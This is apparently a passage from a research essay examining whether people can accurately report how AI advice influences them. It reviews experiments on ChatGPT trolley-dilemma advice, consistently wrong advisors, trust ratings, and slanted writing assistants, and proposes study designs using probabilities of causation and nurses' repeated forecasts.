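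A group that receives no advice would also help, because it shows what people say on their own. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included such a group, of 111 people in Japan. Half approved of diverting the trolley, but only 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each received advice on one of four problems, including the two trolley dilemmas, and then said what they would have chosen without it. Comparing those hypothetical choices with the choices of the 111 would have directly tested whether people can judge how they would have answered without advice.

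Ikeda instead treated people's hypothetical choices as correct, and counted someone as influenced if her hypothetical choice differed from her actual one. By this measure, people who worry about making wrong decisions were more open to influence, but people who trust AI were no more open to it than others. If the American results are any guide, though, this measures who admits to being influenced. People who doubt their own decisions may just be more willing to say that someone else's opinion swayed them. Ikeda also found no significant effect of advice in the footbridge case, so the size of the effect that people supposedly missed varies a lot between studies.

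### Following an advisor that was always wrong

People can also be asked to rate the advisor instead of reporting on themselves. They can remember that an AI kept getting things wrong, even though they can't remember what they would have decided without its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared such ratings with what people did in four experiments.

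Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on topics like physics and probability, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered those again. In the first experiment, the advisor was the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. Participants learned the right answer after each of these conversations. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's original answer.

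After the advisor had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, 61% of participants still switched to its answer in the fifth. Yet they later rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. They also knew that it made mistakes, rating how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7 on average, against 3.0 in the group whose advisor had always been right.

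There are at least three reasons to be careful about concluding that people don't know what they rely on. First, the fifth question was one on which participants had almost no confidence (21% on average), and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have switched by chance. Second, the rating was about following the advisor in general, and someone who is more or less guessing may listen to a source she considers poor. Third, participants may have followed the argument rather than the advisor, since someone can accept what looks like a valid calculation and still think badly of its source.

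The third reason is that participants rated the advisor after learning whether its fifth answer was right, and for half of them it was wrong. So the 2.5 partly reflects the opinion of people who had just learned that the advisor had misled them again, and they may have had a different opinion when they switched.

Groups that relied more on an advisor usually rated it higher too. Participants switched more often (95%) for the advisor that had always been right, and they rated it higher (4.1). In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and human advisors, a record of being right made people rely more on the AI but had little effect on how much they relied on the humans. Reliability ratings showed the same pattern, although participants thought that the accurate humans and the accurate AI had made errors about equally often.

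In the second experiment, in which nobody learned the right answers, the ratings seemed to be more sensitive to the advisor's quality than behaviour was. About 90% of participants switched on the fifth question whatever the advisor's record, but they rated the advisor that was always right as making fewer errors than the others (3.0 against 4.0). Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been dimly aware of the advisor's unreliability without acting on it. A simpler possibility, which they also raise in part, is that the two measures differ because the ratings covered all five conversations and the 90% figure covers only the fifth question. In the first four conversations, when participants disagreed with the advisor, they switched 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Their behaviour over the whole session was therefore sensitive to quality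 too, and looks insensitive only when judged by the fifth question, the one they knew least about.

The third experiment, with 420 participants, shows a clearer mismatch. Some participants talked with the AI as before, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. This time the last question was the one each participant had been most confidently right about, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. After a conversation, 42% gave up their right answer, compared with 17% after a hint. Participants rated the conversational AI as more likely to be mistaken than the hints, but they also rated it as more persuasive, which matches what they did. A researcher who asked only about mistakes would have wrongly expected people to follow the hints more.

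This gives some support to the defenders of self-reports, since answers to the question closest to influence best matched the actual influence. The support is limited because all these comparisons are between group averages, which don't show that the people whom the AI moved most were the ones who called it persuasive. Jones and colleagues have one result about individuals. In the first three experiments, participants filled in a questionnaire about how open they are to persuasion in general. People who scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, so people know a little about how persuadable they are. But this result came mainly from questions about whether they enjoy thinking hard, and answers to those are hardly reports of being influenced.

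None of the four experiments asked participants how far the advice had moved them, although the recorded first answers would have made their replies easy to check. In a study that did ask, the nurse could enter a first estimate, which the screen then hides, see the AI's figure and enter a final estimate. Later she would say what she thinks she would have forecast without the AI. If her first estimates averaged 20 patients away from the AI's figure, but she remembers them as only 12 away, the gap is 8 patients. Some of that gap could come from ordinary forgetting and second thoughts, which a group without advice would be used to estimate. The rest would be influence she had missed. Unlike the correlations that Morris and colleagues reported, this would measure the size of the influence.

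### What trust ratings predict

Researchers who study AI advice ask participants about trust far more often than about influence. If trust ratings closely predicted reliance, they could serve as a rough measure of how much weight a person gives the advice.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each assessed eight factual claims while shown an AI's verdict on each. For every claim, they chose between using the verdict and doing more research. After the last claim, they filled in a trust questionnaire. The correlation between trust and how often people used the AI's verdict was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance (0.425 squared).

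A correlation of that size is useful for comparing groups but poor for judging individuals. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in about 64% of random pairs of participants, the one who reports more trust will also be the one who relies more on the advice, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

The overall correlation between trust and reliance is positive, but the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This could happen if the groups that trusted the AI more also relied on it much more, but Warren and colleagues found no such differences between the groups. One set of signs is presumably a mistake, and even if the group correlations were positive, all three would be smaller than the overall one. The 0.425 is therefore best treated as a rough figure.

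The same study shows how people can truthfully report using an explanation that made no difference to their decisions. Participants who saw explanations in ordinary language said they had used them in about 60% of their decisions, compared with 34% for those whose "explanation" only restated the AI's verdict. Yet the groups used the verdict about equally often, and the explanations did not detectably help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants with real explanations did read less. Only 55% to 57% of them opened every piece of evidence behind the verdicts, compared with 83% of those without. Apparently people used the explanations in place of evidence that would have led them to much the same decisions.

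An older study, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), gave another reason to doubt researchers' reliance on trust ratings. Participants judged from photographs whether plates of food were high in fat, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, while others showed four similar plates of known fat content. Participants trusted and preferred the lists, but they were better at catching the AI's errors with the similar plates.

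The ratings also depended on the task. Participants trusted the similar plates more when they had to predict what the AI would say than when they judged the food themselves. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that neither trust ratings nor artificial tasks reliably predict how well people will do with a system. Catching errors differs somewhat from resisting influence, because someone who ignores the AI altogether will never accept one of its errors. Still, a designer who chose the explanation people trusted would have left them more exposed to bad advice.

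What researchers mean by trust also matters. Ikeda used a questionnaire about AI in general, with statements such as "AI is beneficial to society", and it did not predict which people said their choice had changed. Warren and colleagues asked people about a particular system after they had worked with it for half an hour. Ratings of this second kind are very likely closer to behaviour, though this may be partly because people are looking back at what they have just done.

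### Ratings made after the decision

Researchers often want to claim that an explanation makes people trust the AI and that this trust then makes them follow its advice. If so, trust *mediates* the effect of the explanation. The usual analysis checks whether the explanation raises trust, whether people with more trust rely more on the AI, and whether the explanation's effect on reliance shrinks or disappears among people with the same level of trust.

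All three checks can succeed even when trust had no effect on whether people followed the advice. Suppose that 100 people see advice with an explanation and 60 follow it, while another 100 see the advice alone and 40 follow it. Afterwards, everyone rates their trust in the AI from 1 to 7. The people who followed the advice rate their trust at 5 because they want to feel that following it was sensible, and the others rate theirs at 3.

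| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice, trust rating 5 | 60 | 40 |
| Did not follow it, trust rating 3 | 40 | 60 |
| Average trust rating | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The explanation raised average trust from 3.8 to 4.2, and people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice. Among people who gave the same trust rating, the explanation made no difference to whether they followed the advice, because everyone who answered 5 had followed it and everyone who answered 3 had not. A researcher using a standard analysis would conclude that trust fully accounts for the explanation's effect, although in this example each person's decision determined their trust rating.

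Real data are never this neat, but a milder version of the problem affects any rating collected after the decision. One example is the 0.425 in the fact-checking study, where participants filled in the trust questionnaire after all eight decisions. Krügel and colleagues also collected their plausibility ratings after the footbridge judgements, so the ratings could not show whether the sense of plausibility or the judgement came first.

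Asking people how much they trust the AI before they decide keeps the decision from affecting their rating, but another factor may still cause both trust and reliance. For example, someone who knows nothing about nutrition may trust the AI because she can't spot its errors, and follow its advice because she has no answer of her own. Raising her trust might then have no effect on whether she follows the advice. Asking first could also change how people decide, though an experiment with trust questionnaires by Schrills and colleagues found no sign of that.

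It is better to change trust directly, for instance by randomly assigning the AI a good or bad record. Jones and colleagues did this, and a good record increased reliance when participants learned the right answers. But this doesn't prove that trust explains the increase. Bare hints with a good record also did better than those with a bad one (25% against 6%), and Jones and colleagues point out that people may have learned only that this source's answers tend to be right, much as one learns that a weather app is usually accurate. Whether to call that trust is partly a matter of definition. Testing a warmer sort of trust, in which people feel that the AI is on their side, would need a separate experiment.

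An experiment can be more informative when it changes trust but finds no change in reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues tested warning labels that lowered trust in a flattering chatbot but had no clear effect on its influence, so the drop in trust probably did not reduce that influence by much.

### Suggestions from writing assistants

Krügel and colleagues excluded from their analysis anyone who didn't know that they had received advice or which side it supported. Any mistake the remaining participants made was therefore about how the advice affected their own judgement. AI can also influence people who don't notice that they are being given an opinion.

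In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that offered to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey about social media afterwards. Most of them did not notice that the assistant was slanted.

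A suggestion of this kind differs from advice in what the person thinks she is deciding. When the nurse sees a forecast of 60, she knows it is a claim about tomorrow that she can reject. When an assistant offers to finish her sentence, she decides whether the words are good enough, and may accept them to save typing. Her opinion can shift without her ever weighing someone else's. After writing the sentence, she may also come to regard it as her own view, as the students in the busing study did with opinions they had picked up in a discussion.

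It makes little sense to ask someone "Would you have said the same without the advice?" when she doesn't think she had any. Researchers have to ask whether she noticed the assistant's slant and, separately, whether she thinks her opinion changed. The answers can differ, because someone who notices that an assistant keeps praising social media may feel sure that noticing the praise kept it from affecting her.

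So these results are not good evidence about how well people judge the influence of advice they know they are getting. They probably show people at their least aware. Advice is becoming harder to separate from writing help, though, because the same chatbot may recommend a decision and then offer to draft the email announcing it.

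## Whether experiments on groups can explain one person's decision

When the nurse says "Its explanation made sense", she is talking about one forecast. An experiment that shows explanations to a random half of 200 nurses measures the average effect of explanations across the group. Someone who defends stated reasons can therefore accept the experiment's results and still believe her.

This defence is easiest to make when an experiment finds no effect. Suppose that 50 in 100 nurses follow the AI's advice whether or not it comes with an explanation. The explanation may have done nothing, or it may have persuaded ten nurses who would otherwise have ignored the advice and put off ten others who spotted a flaw in the reasoning. The average effect is zero either way, but in the second case ten nurses can truthfully say that the explanation convinced them. Most experiments would also be too small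 to detect the effect of an explanation that persuaded two nurses in 100 and put off nobody, yet those two would still be right to say that it convinced them.

If we always accepted this objection, we could never refute anyone's stated reasons, because anyone could claim to be an exception. But experiments can put an upper limit on how many people are exceptions.

### The share of people for whom advice made the difference

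Among the people who made a given decision after the advice, the *probability of necessity* is the share who would have decided differently under some alternative, such as no advice, the opposite advice, or the same advice without its explanation. The probability depends on which alternative the researcher picks.

Nobody can observe this share directly, because nobody gets both the advice and the alternative. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how low and how high it can be. If a share p₁ of people endorse an act after the advice, and a share p₀ endorse it under the alternative, then in a randomised experiment

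$$\frac{\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; \text{probability of necessity} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

The lower limit is easy to derive with the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which 70% of people endorsed pushing the stranger when ChatGPT argued for it and 27% when it argued against. Take 100 people whom ChatGPT advised to push, 70 of whom endorsed pushing. Chance decided who got which advice, so if these same 100 people had got the opposite advice, about 27 of them would have endorsed pushing. Even if all 27 are among the 70, that leaves 43 who endorsed pushing but would have rejected it under the opposite advice. The lower limit is therefore

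$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.70 - 0.27}{0.70} \approx 0.61$$

So at least 61% of the people who endorsed pushing after ChatGPT advised it would have rejected it if ChatGPT had advised against it. Given the size of the groups, this minimum could be anywhere from about 49% to 71%. The upper limit is 100%, so it's possible that all of them would have rejected it.

The true figure depends on how many people do the opposite of what an AI tells them. This table shows three ways to divide 100 people that all produce the observed 70% and 27%.

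| | Nobody defies the advice | 10 people defy it | 27 people defy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse pushing whatever the advice | 27 | 17 | 0 |
| Do as the advice says | 43 | 53 | 70 |
| Do the opposite of the advice | 0 | 10 | 27 |
| Reject pushing whatever the advice | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| Probability of necessity | 43/70 = 61% | 53/70 = 76% | 70/70 = 100% |

If researchers assume that nobody defies the advice, only the first column is possible and the lower limit becomes the exact value. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Epidemiologists make the same assumption when they suppose that exposure to a hazard never protects anyone from the disease.

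How reasonable that is for AI advice is partly an empirical question. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people look at photographs of faces and say how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then told them whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and they could revise their answer. They moved away from the AI's verdict only 1.9% of the time, but they left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time, so about one in eleven changed answers moved away from the verdict. Some of those were presumably slips or second thoughts. People may also defy a chatbot more readily over killing a stranger than over someone's age. It is therefore safer to say "at least 61%" than "61%" for the trolley experiment.

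Courts have used similar reasoning to decide whether a hazard caused someone's illness. They have often required that exposure more than double the risk, which by the formula makes the probability of necessity greater than 50%. ChatGPT's advice would meet that standard when compared with the opposite advice, because it multiplied the rate of endorsement by about 2.6. When it is compared with no advice, the result depends on how many people would endorse pushing without any. If 30% would, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is (70 − 30)/70, or 57%, but if half would, it is only 29%.

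### Checking reasons without knowing who was right

The experiment can't show which of the 70 people the advice influenced. Someone who would have endorsed pushing whichever advice they read gave the same answer, after reading the same text, as someone who would have rejected it under the opposite advice. They differ only in how they would have answered in the other group, which can't be observed because each person was in only one group.

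Researchers can still use these limits to check a whole set of reports. Suppose they ask the 70 people whether the opposite advice would have changed their judgement, and 20 say yes. At least 43 should have said yes, so at least 23 of those who said no are wrong, though nobody can say which ones. If 43 had said yes, the total would match the experiment, but this would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because 54 of the 70 answers could still be wrong. This would happen if the 27 people who would have endorsed pushing whatever the advice all said yes, and 27 of the 43 people whom the advice moved said no.

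When an experiment finds no effect, the same method limits how many people the defenders' objection could apply to. When ChatGPT advised pushing, 70% endorsed it if the advice came with an argument and 77% if it didn't. The argument's probability of necessity is therefore between zero and (1 − 0.77)/0.70, or 33%. So up to a third of the people who endorsed pushing after reading the argument could truthfully say that they would have rejected it without the argument. The share would be that high only if, out of every 100 people, the argument persuaded all 23 who would have rejected the bare advice and put off 30 of the 77 who would have accepted it. That is hard to believe, but the argument could easily have persuaded ten people and put off 17.

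This experiment therefore can't refute one participant who says that the argument changed her mind, but it can show that some participants are wrong if enough of them say so. If 50 of the 70 said it, at least 27 would be wrong.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that information about the participants can narrow the limits. Suppose researchers had asked people beforehand whether they enjoy philosophical arguments, and half said yes. Among those who enjoy them, 80% endorse pushing with the argument and 67% without it. Among the rest, 60% endorse pushing with the argument and 87% without it. The overall averages are still 70% and 77%, but now the argument must have persuaded at least 13 in every 100 of the people who enjoy arguments. They make up about 9% of everyone who endorsed pushing after reading the argument, so the lower limit rises from zero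 to about 9%. Effects that cancel out in the whole group can show up in subgroups, if researchers choose the right subgroups to compare.

### Many decisions by one person

Researchers can get closer to explaining one of the nurse's decisions by studying many of them. Her first estimate of 40 shows roughly what she would have forecast without advice. For datasets that recorded a first decision, *Beyond AI advice* used it to calculate a switching rate for each participant. But a first answer can't show whether the explanation affected her final forecast, because she gives it before seeing either the AI's figure or the explanation. To test that, researchers have to vary the explanation from one of her decisions to the next.

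Suppose she makes 160 forecasts, and an explanation accompanies the AI's figure on a random half of them. She follows the AI on 64 of the 80 days with an explanation and on 48 of the 80 without. Tian and Pearl's formula, which applies to days as well as to people, gives a lower limit of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or 25%, so the explanation made the difference on at least 16 of the 64 days when she saw it and followed the AI. Nobody can tell which days those were. If she had followed the AI on every day with an explanation and on no day without one, the lower limit would be 100%, and "its explanation made sense" would be believable on any day she said it.

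People differ enough that a group average can misdescribe one person. In the study by Kovach and colleagues, 377 participants each judged 160 faces. Thirty-two participants never changed an answer, and another 302 changed fewer than half of theirs. If one of the 32 had said that the AI raised her estimate of someone's age, her unchanged answers would be enough to show that she was wrong, without any statistics. On average, people stopped adjusting their answers after an "over 21" verdict if they were already about 62% sure that the person was over 21, and there was a similar cut-off for "under 21". But only 47% of individuals clearly had both cut-offs, though 160 faces may have been too few to detect them in some of the others.

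Averaging each person's results first can change which advisor seems most influential. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* estimated the weight on advice at 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert when it pooled all the forecasts. When it averaged person by person, the weights were 0.38 for the company's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The second calculation also capped extreme values and left out cases where the estimate and the advice were close, and each person made only two forecasts with each source, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

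Repeated decisions are informative only if they are comparable, and they may not be if the person changes. If explanations raise the nurse's chance of following the AI by 40 points in her first 80 forecasts and not at all in the next 80, the average of 20 points doesn't describe their effect on her at any time. She might change because she learns how accurate the AI is, or because she gets bored and stops reading the explanations.

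Carry-over from one decision to the next is harder to deal with. If she learns from Monday's explanation that public holidays fill the emergency department, she can use that on Thursday, when she gets no explanation. Her decisions on days with and without explanations then become more alike, so the explanation's effect looks smaller than it is. Randomising the order doesn't solve this, because every day without an explanation may still follow one with an explanation. Researchers can check for carry-over by testing whether her response depends on what she saw the day before.

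The evidence is mixed on how serious these problems are. Kovach and colleagues saw no change in how people revised their answers over the 160 faces. People seemed to adjust a little less after a verdict that looked wrong to them, but this effect almost disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. But *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that receiving AI advice increased people's confidence in both themselves and the AI more than working alone did. If those gains last, someone would be more confident in herself and the AI at her fiftieth decision than at her first.

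How much each factor sways a person may also depend on the kind of task. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants' preference for the advisor that shared only their values weakened when they considered letting the same advisors consult, draft messages or act for them on new tasks, shifting by 12.9 percentage points towards the advisor that matched both their values and their decision. Someone who accurately says what sways her when she asks for advice could therefore be wrong about what would sway her when she delegates.

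### A direct test of stated reasons

Researchers can't check one person's stated reasons with an experiment on groups, and by studying a series of that person's decisions they can check the reasons only as claims about habits. But most people who explain why they follow an AI are at least partly describing their habits. Researchers could test those claims by randomly varying the advice and using the matched observers and fitted weights that Morris and colleagues used to study choices of homes and films.

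In such a study, several hundred nurses would each make 160 forecasts. For each forecast, the nurse would write down a first estimate, see the AI's figure and then give a final estimate. Three features of the advice would vary independently and at random: whether the AI reports high confidence, whether it gives an explanation, and whether a senior colleague agrees with it. Straight after the last forecast, each nurse would say how much further each feature had moved her towards the AI's figure. Nurses would give amounts because they could rank the three features correctly and still underestimate the effect of each.

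The researchers would fit each nurse's weights from her forecasts. They would also pay observers, each matched to one nurse, to review all 160 of her forecasts and estimate the same weights.

Nurses might do better than the observers only because they already knew their own habits. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest adding an influence that people would find hard to predict, such as a subtle visual cue, and checking whether they can report how it changed their choices. Here the AI's figure could appear to the left of the nurse's own estimate on half the forecasts and to the right on the others. A pilot study would need to show that position makes a difference, and that people who read a description of the task can't guess which side has more influence. It would also help to vary something that has no effect, such as the colour of a border, to identify nurses who claim that every odd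 detail influenced them.

This invented table shows one nurse's results, with three reports she might give. Each number is how much a feature added to her weight of advice.

| Feature | Fitted weight | Observer's guess | Accurate report | Report no better than the observer's | Mistaken report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Explanation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
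| Senior colleague agrees | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| AI's figure on the left | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average error | | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.175 |

If nurses typically gave reports like the accurate one, with an average error a third of the observers', they would know something about their decisions that an outsider can't work out. The strongest evidence would be the nurse's estimate of 0.05 for position. It is only half the true effect, but she had no theory that would have led her to it, and the observer missed the effect entirely.

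If people's reports were no better than the observers', they would still be useful to a designer, since both correctly rank high confidence at or near the top. But the designer could get the same information by paying someone to look through the logs. This result would fit Nisbett and Wilson's view that people infer their reasons, but would not prove it.

The mistaken report would lead a designer to lengthen explanations instead of displaying the AI's confidence. If most reports were like this, researchers should stop using them to find out what influences people. But they would first have to rule out a poor model or a badly put question, the two faults that Rakow identified in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (2014). One check is to leave 40 of each nurse's forecasts out of the fitting and see whether her fitted weights predict them better than her reported weights do.

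A mixed result seems more likely than any of these. Nurses might do better than observers on confidence and explanations but know nothing about position. Defenders of self-reports would then be right about the features people think about, and sceptics about the rest.

A single nurse's numbers would be too rough to support any of these conclusions. If her weight of advice varies from forecast to forecast with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of each fitted weight is about

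$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{160}} \approx 0.05$$

so her 0.05 for the explanation could easily be zero. Researchers would need to average the errors over hundreds of nurses and their observers. Halving the standard error for one nurse would take 640 forecasts, by which time she would probably have changed how she makes them.

Morris and colleagues suggest adding a second experiment to the same study, in which a random half of the nurses would get guidance on paying attention to their own thinking as they decide. If those nurses' reports were more accurate, the improvement would be unlikely to come from better theories about nurses in general.

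### How close existing studies come

No study of AI advice seems to have done all of this. The closest is an online shopping experiment in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend. For each product, participants read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary or the reviews came first, and whether they were positive or negative. Participants rated the product after each step, which showed how much each source changed their rating. They then ranked the sources by how helpful they had been.

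In about two-thirds of cases, people gave the higher rank to the source that had moved them more. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had moved them more, and in only about 5% did they make the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

That may be true, but the figures are hard to reconcile. The paper also reports that the AI summary was more influential in 27% to 28% of cases. Together, these figures would mean that people practically never recognised when the summary had moved them more, although the paper also reports that they tended to rank it higher when it had moved them further. Helpfulness also differs from influence, since a review that confirms what someone already thinks may help her a great deal without changing her rating. Four products per person are also far too few to estimate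 anyone's weights.

Other studies provide some of the evidence needed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) measured separately whether people recognised an AI's influence and how much their decisions changed, so the two can be compared. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants reported what they had relied on in each trial. They agreed with the AI on 50% of the trials in which they said they had used the evidence and 64% of the others, so their reports were somewhat related to their behaviour. But participants chose when to use the evidence, and may have done so when they already doubted the AI.

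The largest comparison of stated and fitted weights involving AI covers how people rate its answers, not whether they follow its advice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 chatbot responses. People who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave less weight to length when they rated responses, but their ratings of how much they valued general qualities such as creativity or safety did not predict this. A study of AI advice would therefore do better to ask about specific things on the screen than about qualities like "clarity". Chen, Zheng and Zhu could not estimate each person's weights well because they had a median of only six conversations per person.

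Collecting enough decisions from one person is feasible, since half of the participants in the study by Kovach and colleagues judged all 160 faces within 40 minutes. At the end, participants answered questions about the AI's accuracy and their own confidence, but nobody asked how much the AI's verdicts had influenced them.
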